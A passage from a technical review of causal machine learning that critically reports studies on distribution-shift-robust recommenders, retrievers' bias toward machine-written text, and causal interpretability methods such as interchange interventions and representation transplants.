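Wang and colleagues tested COR on simulated users whose income rose, on food orders from the Chinese platform Meituan, and on restaurant reviews from Yelp. The shift was a change in users' spending level between weekdays and weekends in the Meituan data, and a move to another US state in the Yelp data. They compared COR with five other recommenders, including a factorisation machine (FM), which uses the current features, and MultiVAE, which uses only the history. The table shows recall, the share of a user's held-out choices that appear among the top 20 recommendations (simulated data) or the top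 50 (Meituan and Yelp).

| Dataset | Before the change, best other method | Before the change, COR | After the change, best other method | After the change, COR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 36.9% | 36.3% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Meituan | 12.2% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Yelp | 15.4% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.2% |

COR did about as well as the other methods on familiar data and clearly better after the change, so a general gain in accuracy does not explain its advantage. In the simulation, newly better-off users chose expensive items 77% of the time. Expensive items made up 81% of COR's recommendations to these users, 47% of FM's, and 12% of those from a method that relied on purchase history.

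COR's gains in the simulation came mostly from being given the detailed causal graph that had generated the data. Without that graph, its recall after the change fell to 11.1%, barely above FM's 10.7%. On Yelp, the counterfactual step, the most distinctively causal part of COR, contributed little. Using the real history in step 2 instead of an empty one lowered recall only from 14.2% to 13.8%. The Yelp shift is also unusual, because people who move from Florida to Michigan need restaurants in Michigan whatever their tastes. Any model that uses the new location therefore has a large advantage, and FM's recall was indeed more than twice MultiVAE's.

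No independent reproduction of these gains seems to have been published. Li and Yang (2024), in *Cross-Domain Causal Preference Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, criticise COR for needing an expert to specify its causal graph. They instead learn the graph from two domains with the same users, such as films and books. They simulate a change in user attributes by varying the proportion of men and women in the test data. But this changes who the users are, whereas COR was designed for changes within the same person.

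### Popularity bias in recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to predict the next item from a user's history. Developers often tune these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of an item the user chose relative to one they did not. If 80% of the chosen items but only 30% of the others are popular, the model can reduce its loss by favouring popular items for everyone.

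Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*. After DPO, their model recommended the most popular items more often than before, and unpopular ones less often. They propose CausalDPO, which groups training examples by their internal representations and treats the groups as domains. It then minimises

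$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(p_m,p_{m'})$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of the model's outputs for the chosen items in group $m$, and MMD measures the distance between two distributions. The penalty discourages the model from treating one group differently from another.

CausalDPO had the best score on all four measures in each of three datasets: Yelp data with a shift in popularity, film ratings from a later period, and book ratings adjusted to imitate full exposure. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was 17%. The absolute figures are low. On Yelp, the right item was among the top ten recommendations 1.53% of the time, compared with 1.02% for the next best method.

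The causal interpretation depends on whether the groups match the real confounders. In the Yelp data they roughly followed popularity, which is encouraging, but the training data do not identify the confounders. If one group really prefers popular items, forcing the outputs to match across groups removes a real preference. Applying the same penalty to random groups would be a useful control. CausalDPO also did better than other DPO variants when there was no shift, so part of its gain may be a general improvement in accuracy. The main results all come from logged or adjusted data, so they don't show how users would respond to its recommendations.

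### A live test at Spotify

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) tested a causal method on Spotify users in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*. They worked on the model that ranks songs for personalised playlists. Its training log contained songs that an earlier system had selected, and was further filtered by what listeners engaged with. In use, the model scores a much broader set of songs.

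They divide an item's features into a part $C$ that affects the outcome $Y$, such as whether someone plays the song, and a part $N$ that does not. If the old system gave songs with a certain style of cover mainly to heavy listeners, who would play more of anything, the cover would indicate a heavy listener, and a model might learn to favour that style. The cover would be a misleading signal among the new candidates.

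They therefore look for an item representation $g$ that maximises

$$I(g;Y\mid Z)-\lambda\,I(g;Z)$$

where $Z$ is the information about the user and the listening session. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a representation that helps to predict the outcome once the user is known. The second penalises it for revealing who the user is. The model still receives $Z$ directly, so it can take the user into account.

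If $g$ contains both $C$ and $N$, the first term is the same as for $C$ alone, because $N$ does not affect the outcome. The penalty grows by $\lambda\,I(N;Z\mid C)$, so $C$ alone scores better whenever $N$ holds extra information about the user. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the representation also loses useful parts of $C$, because the songs that suit a listener also contain information about that listener. The researchers advise raising $\lambda$ until accuracy on familiar data falls by more than an acceptable amount.

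Under the same assumptions, a perfect predictor given $C$ and $Z$ would already ignore $N$. The penalty must therefore be correcting imperfect learning. For example, an ordinary network can learn to infer the listener's tastes from the cover more easily than from the full record in $Z$. The advantage of the generative image classifiers also came from how models learn from limited data.

A second network learns to match item representations to users, and training adjusts the representations so that this network fails. At Spotify, this cut the measured information about users in the representations to a fifth or less.

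They first ran a controlled test using real users and videos from KuaiRand, a public dataset. They simulated the clicks and added a feature that had no effect on the clicks but correlated with the user in training. For the shifted test, they assigned that feature at random and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each model scored a clicked video above an unclicked one, averaged over 100 runs.

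| Method | Feature as in training | Feature assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| DCCL, an earlier causal method | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Inverse propensity weighting, exact weights | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Felekis and colleagues | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary model, feature randomised in training | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The new method's results were close to those in the last row, which require knowing which feature is misleading. Inverse propensity weighting was perfectly stable but less accurate, because a few very large weights dominated its training. DCCL, which the video company Kuaishou has used in production, showed no gain. DCCL targets popularity and conformity, and this shift involved neither, so the result is not a failed reproduction. It does show that a causal method for one bias may not help with another.

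In a two-week live A/B test, Felekis and colleagues randomly assigned millions of users to either the existing model or a version of the same size that used the penalty. The two models had performed about equally on held-out logs. Listeners given the new version streamed 0.75% more tracks (95% confidence interval 0.54% to 0.96%), skipped 0.61% fewer and played 0.50% more minutes. These percentages are small, but the company's previous complete rebuild of the model had produced gains of similar size.

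Listeners were randomly assigned, so differences between them cannot explain the result. It is less certain that the gain came from removing a spurious path, because the penalty restricts the model and many kinds of restriction can improve generalisation. Felekis and colleagues also acknowledge that $Z$ almost certainly omits some confounders at Spotify, so the conditions of their theorem do not fully hold there.

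### Why search models favour machine-written text

Text written by language models is filling search engine collections, a shift that existing search logs don't cover. Many dense retrievers, which compare queries and documents as vectors, rank this text above human text with the same meaning.

In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose a causal explanation. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is usually low for machine-written text. They had a model rewrite documents at different levels of randomness. Versions with lower average perplexity received higher average relevance scores, although human reviewers found few differences in quality.

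The meaning of a document could affect both its perplexity and its score, so they used the document's source (human or machine) as an instrument, meaning a variable that changes perplexity but is unrelated to meaning. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{average score, machine}-\text{average score, human}}{\text{average perplexity, machine}-\text{average perplexity, human}}$$

If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the score by 0.5, then $\hat\beta=-0.05$. Of the 18 estimates, one for each of six retrievers on each of three datasets, 16 were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant. The paper also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, training to predict missing words and training to retrieve documents move a document's vector in related directions. That would explain why a retriever built on a language model gives predictable text higher scores.

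Their correction subtracts $\hat\beta$ times the perplexity from each document's score. In the example, the human text has perplexity 30 and gains 1.5 points, while its machine version has perplexity 20 and gains 1.0, which cancels the machine version's 0.5-point advantage. They estimated $\hat\beta$ from only 128 training examples and applied the correction without retraining the retrievers.

The next table shows how much higher each retriever ranked human-written documents than machine-written ones, as a percentage of the average of the two ranking scores. Negative numbers mean the retriever ranked machine-written documents higher.

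| Retriever | General web search, before → after | COVID research, before → after | Scientific papers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −24 → 6 | −40 → −18 | −3 → 29 |
| ANCE | −21 → 35 | −34 → −2 | −2 → 26 |
| TAS-B | −49 → −10 | −73 → −37 | −2 → 23 |
| Contriever | −22 → −5 | −62 → −31 | −7 → 2 |

The correction usually lowered ranking accuracy by less than two points, though BERT's fell by almost eight on COVID research. It also often overcorrected. On scientific papers, three of these retrievers had almost no bias before the correction but strongly preferred human text after it.

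This overshooting matters for the causal claim. The formula for $\hat\beta$ makes the correction close the average gap on the documents used to estimate it, whether or not perplexity caused the gap. The instrument is valid only if machine writing affects the score through perplexity alone. If machine writing also changes vocabulary or style in ways that affect the score, $\hat\beta$ wrongly counts those effects as effects of perplexity.

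Two studies from 2026 suggest that it does. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested retrievers before and after training on human relevance labels. On a set of scientific claims, Contriever initially favoured human text by 19.9%. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labelled passages, it favoured machine text by 25.5%. The paper also tested whether a retriever gave the higher score to the version of a passage that was more predictable to it, as measured by perplexity. This happened near 50% of the time, as expected by chance, although the perplexity measure may be imprecise for a retrained retriever.

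In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trace retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the relevance labels used in training. Passages that people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO tended to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to use this style as a proxy for relevance. All five retrievers that relied on such labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, while the other eight had mixed preferences. But perplexity correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03). Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing perplexity and word rarity between relevant and irrelevant training passages, and also by removing the direction associated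 with these traits from the retrievers' vectors.

Perplexity is therefore probably one sign of the style that retrievers rank higher, not the main cause of the bias. The correction in *Perplexity Trap* still reduced the bias in many tests, so a correction's success does not prove that its causal graph is right.

### Simulations, held-out logs and live experiments

Simulations give the clearest evidence about mechanism because the researcher can change one feature and hold the rest fixed, as in the KuaiRand test. They cannot show how common that change is in real use, and they can favour a method by building in its assumptions, as COR's simulation did with COR's causal graph.

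Held-out logs record real behaviour, but mostly towards items that the old system displayed. A recommendation that a user would have loved counts as an error if the old system never displayed it. The Baidu and Spotify studies suggest that a team choosing models only by their scores on logged data could adopt a change that doesn't reliably help and miss one that does. At Baidu, corrections that improved click prediction did not reliably improve ranking as judged by experts. At Spotify, two models looked equivalent on the logs, but one produced better results with listeners.

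Live experiments measure the result a company cares about, under the shift that actually occurs. But they are hard for outsiders to repeat, and two weeks of streams and skips may not reflect listeners' long-term satisfaction. An A/B test of two whole models also cannot show whether the penalty helps by reducing the influence of confounders or just by regularising the model. Giving a third group of users a model trained with an equally strong penalty unrelated to the confounders would help to distinguish these explanations.

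## Does causal structure make models easier to interpret?

Interpreting two models might show why one works better, and supporters of causal representations often say that such representations are easier to interpret. But researchers use "causal" in two senses. It can mean that a representation's internal variables match causes in the world, such as the species of a bird or the brightness of the light. It can also mean that an internal variable causes the model's own output, so that changing the variable changes the answer.

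### Causes in the world and causes in the model

A variable inside a model can cause the model's output without representing a cause of the true label. Suppose a classifier identifies waterbirds by computing a score $b$ for the bird's shape and a score $g$ for the background, and answers according to the sign of $b+2g$. Changing $g$ inside the network often changes the answer, so $g$ is a cause of the output, even though the background does not make a bird a waterbird.

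Real networks behave in a similar way. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, trained ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds, the pasted-bird images, and reached 96.8% average accuracy but only 75.8% on the worst group. They then paired each image with a version with its background removed or replaced. One layer at a time, they replaced the network's internal values at the background positions with those from the paired image. In early layers, this reproduced most of the change in output from editing the image itself. In over 90% of the pairs, the replacement stopped working in later layers, typically about 60% of the way through the network, because the background's influence had spread to other positions. They kept only pairs in which the background had affected the output, so these figures don't measure how common that influence is.

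As last-layer retraining showed, a network can also represent the bird but make little use of it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's internal values. If a probe can predict the species from those values, the information is present, but it may not affect the output.

### Giving a recovered variable a name

If a model represented brightness and position as two separate variables, a researcher could see which one differed between two cameras. They could also change only the brightness and check whether the prediction changed when it should not. Neither would be possible if the model blended the two into one variable, because changing that variable would alter both brightness and position.

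The identifiability theorems, however, guarantee recovery of the variables only up to relabelling and rescaling. A model's seventh variable might equal −2.3 with no indication that it represents brightness, or that lower values mean brighter light. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, measured how many labelled examples it takes to match such variables to human concepts. For variables learned by one method on computer-generated images of objects, their linear matching procedure paired 66% correctly with 20 labelled examples, 97% with 100 and all with 1,000.

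A variable can be matched to the correct concept and still predict it poorly. With another learning method on a synthetic dataset, 10,000 labels were enough to match every variable correctly, but the matched variables explained only about 28% of the variation in the concepts.

Labels also can't separate concepts that the representation has merged. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so a method that learns from those changes will not recover either one separately (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that a concept is interpretable only if it lets a model communicate with a human observer, and that separating the factors in the data does not guarantee this.

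### Swapping internal values

To test the second property, researchers propose a small causal model of how the network does a task, and intervene on the network to see whether it behaves as the small model predicts. For example, a language model might have to say whether an item's price falls within a range. The proposed causal model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true.

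| Prompt | Range | Price | Above lower limit? | Below upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3 to $8 | $10 | Yes | No | No |
| Second | $6 to $9 | $5 | No | Yes | No |
| First, with the second prompt's upper-limit check | $3 to $8 | $10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is an interchange intervention. We run the network on the second prompt, copy the internal value that is supposed to hold the upper-limit check, and insert it while the network processes the first prompt. The causal model predicts that the answer will become "yes", although both prompts produce "no" on their own. If it does, that is good evidence that the value plays the proposed role.

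The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if both respond the same way to every such swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. In practice the match is approximate, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the small model predicts.

A network rarely stores a check in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a set of directions in the network's internal values that together hold the variable. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the internal values for the two prompts, and $\Pi$ projects onto those directions, the swap replaces $h_1$ with

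$$h_1+\Pi(h_2-h_1)$$

Training adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the answers the causal model predicts. A background variable could pass this test as easily as a price check, because the test measures only how the network reaches its answer.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing these internal causes helps to predict when a model will make mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

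- deciding whether a price falls within a range
- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter

For each task, they took a causal model from earlier research and located its variables in the network. They then changed details of the prompts that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording.

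Their first method, counterfactual simulation, copies the causal variable from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the resulting answers agree with the causal model, the method predicts that the answer to the new prompt is right. Their second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction.

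They compared these with the language model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

| Task and shift | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
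|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much weaker. It averaged about 0.75 over the ten shifts, compared with 0.72 for the simplest confidence score.

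Some of the advantage of counterfactual simulation comes from prior knowledge, because the method needs a researcher's description of how to solve the task and 10,000 pairs of prompts to locate the variables. A fairer test of the features is to train the same kind of probe on different parts of the network. Over the ten shifts, these probes averaged 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last token of the prompt and 0.68 on the parts of the representation outside the causal variables. So features that cause the output seem to be more reliable signals under a shift, but by a smaller margin than in the headline result.

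The study forecasts the language model's errors but does not make the model more robust. With Chinese names, for example, the model's accuracy on the name task still fell from 98% to 83%. The forecasts also depend on the proposed causal model being a correct way to solve the task. If the variable were the background of a bird photograph, finding that the network still used it would not be a reason to trust the answer.

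### Transplanting part of a representation

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, use a similar operation to make a model more robust. Their example is a panel of people who answer moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who might suffer permanent mental impairment. The answers depend on each person's moral values $U$, which the data do not record. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

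$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,u)$$

The first factor, which they call abduction, is a guess about who answered the question. The second, deduction, is how such a person would answer. A new panel may attract different people, but people with the same values are assumed to answer a given question in the same way everywhere.

The training data determine only the combined prediction. Suppose 76% of a panel would use the drug. One explanation could be that 80% of the panel care mainly about outcomes and 90% of them would use it, compared with 20% of the others. Another could be that 60% care mainly about outcomes and all of them would use it, compared with 40% of the others. Both explanations give 76%, but in a new panel where 30% care mainly about outcomes, the first predicts 41% and the second 58%.

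A representation transplant changes the part of a representation that concerns who answered and keeps the part that concerns how they would answer. Let $w$ be the representation of a question, let $A_s$ and $A_t$ be matrices that read off the likely respondents in panels $s$ and $t$, and let $D$ read off how each type would answer. The transplant is

$$w'=w+L(A_s^\top-A_t^\top)w,\qquad A_s^\top L=A_t^\top L=I,\quad D^\top L=0$$

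Multiplying out gives $A_t^\top w'=A_s^\top w$ and $D^\top w'=D^\top w$, so the transplanted question has the same mix of likely respondents in panel $t$ as the original had in panel $s$, and each type of person gives the same answer to both. Training then uses the same loop as partial transportability, in which an adversary searches over transplants for the plausible domain where the current classifier does worst.

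They tested this on image benchmarks and chose the settings without using the test domain. The table shows accuracy in the new domain, and the last two rows are averages over domains.

| Test | ERM | Best other method | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 10.0% | 10.5% | 76.0% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 66.5% | 68.7% | 69.3% |

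The 76% accuracy on Colored MNIST is impressive because it is about as high as the digit's shape alone allows. But that dataset is built in a way that satisfies the method's assumptions, and on PACS the method did slightly worse than ERM. The other methods' scores come from the original DomainBed study, so a difference in the pretrained network may explain some of the method's small lead on OfficeHome.

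For the moral questions, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim had a Claude model answer 680 dilemmas while imitating people with 27 combinations of values. A predictor split into the two factors was as accurate as an ordinary one on one panel and about five points less accurate on the other two. They describe this as a self-consistency check, since they built the data to satisfy their assumptions.

The transplants do little for interpretability outside that example. Nobody has said what the hidden variable $U$ stands for in a set of drawings and photographs, and the method does not need that information. A method can therefore use causal structure to improve robustness without producing anything a person can interpret.

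### More than one explanation

Several incompatible causal models may explain the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search for explanations exhaustively.

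In one study, researchers found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that did the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network, but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once.

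Such a simple task places few constraints on an explanation, so these counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters can carry out the same function, which would make the choice between them matter less. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that reasonable changes to the analysis produce circuits that are not interchangeable.

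A more flexible search makes the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be non-linear. A perfect match then provides no information about the network, because the mapping can do the computation. Distributed alignment search avoids this by allowing only linear mappings, but this assumes that networks store information linearly.

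Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how it is used. Huang and colleagues' variables predicted errors well even though other explanations may exist. But guaranteeing a model's behaviour under a new shift requires ruling out explanations that fit all the tests so far but predict different behaviour under that shift. Joshi and colleagues point out that seeing the output change when a component is changed does not show that the component is necessary or the only one with that effect. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

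### Readable models that still fail

The rule "if there is grass, answer cow" is easy to understand but fails when the cow is on a beach. A model that explains its predictions through named concepts can have the same fault. Fokkema and colleagues describe a "cow" concept learned from Swiss photographs that partly encodes mountains. Its name makes it seem reliable, but it stops working in flat country.

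Interpreting a model can still help someone repair it. In each of several vision models, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identified ten components that responded to location but not to birds. Holding those components at their average values raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for every model. Wang and Lu trained a module to replace the model's internal values for the background before their influence spread. This raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.0% for group DRO. Their method needs a mask marking the background in every image, even after training. Both repairs, like group labels, relied on a person who already knew which cue was unreliable.
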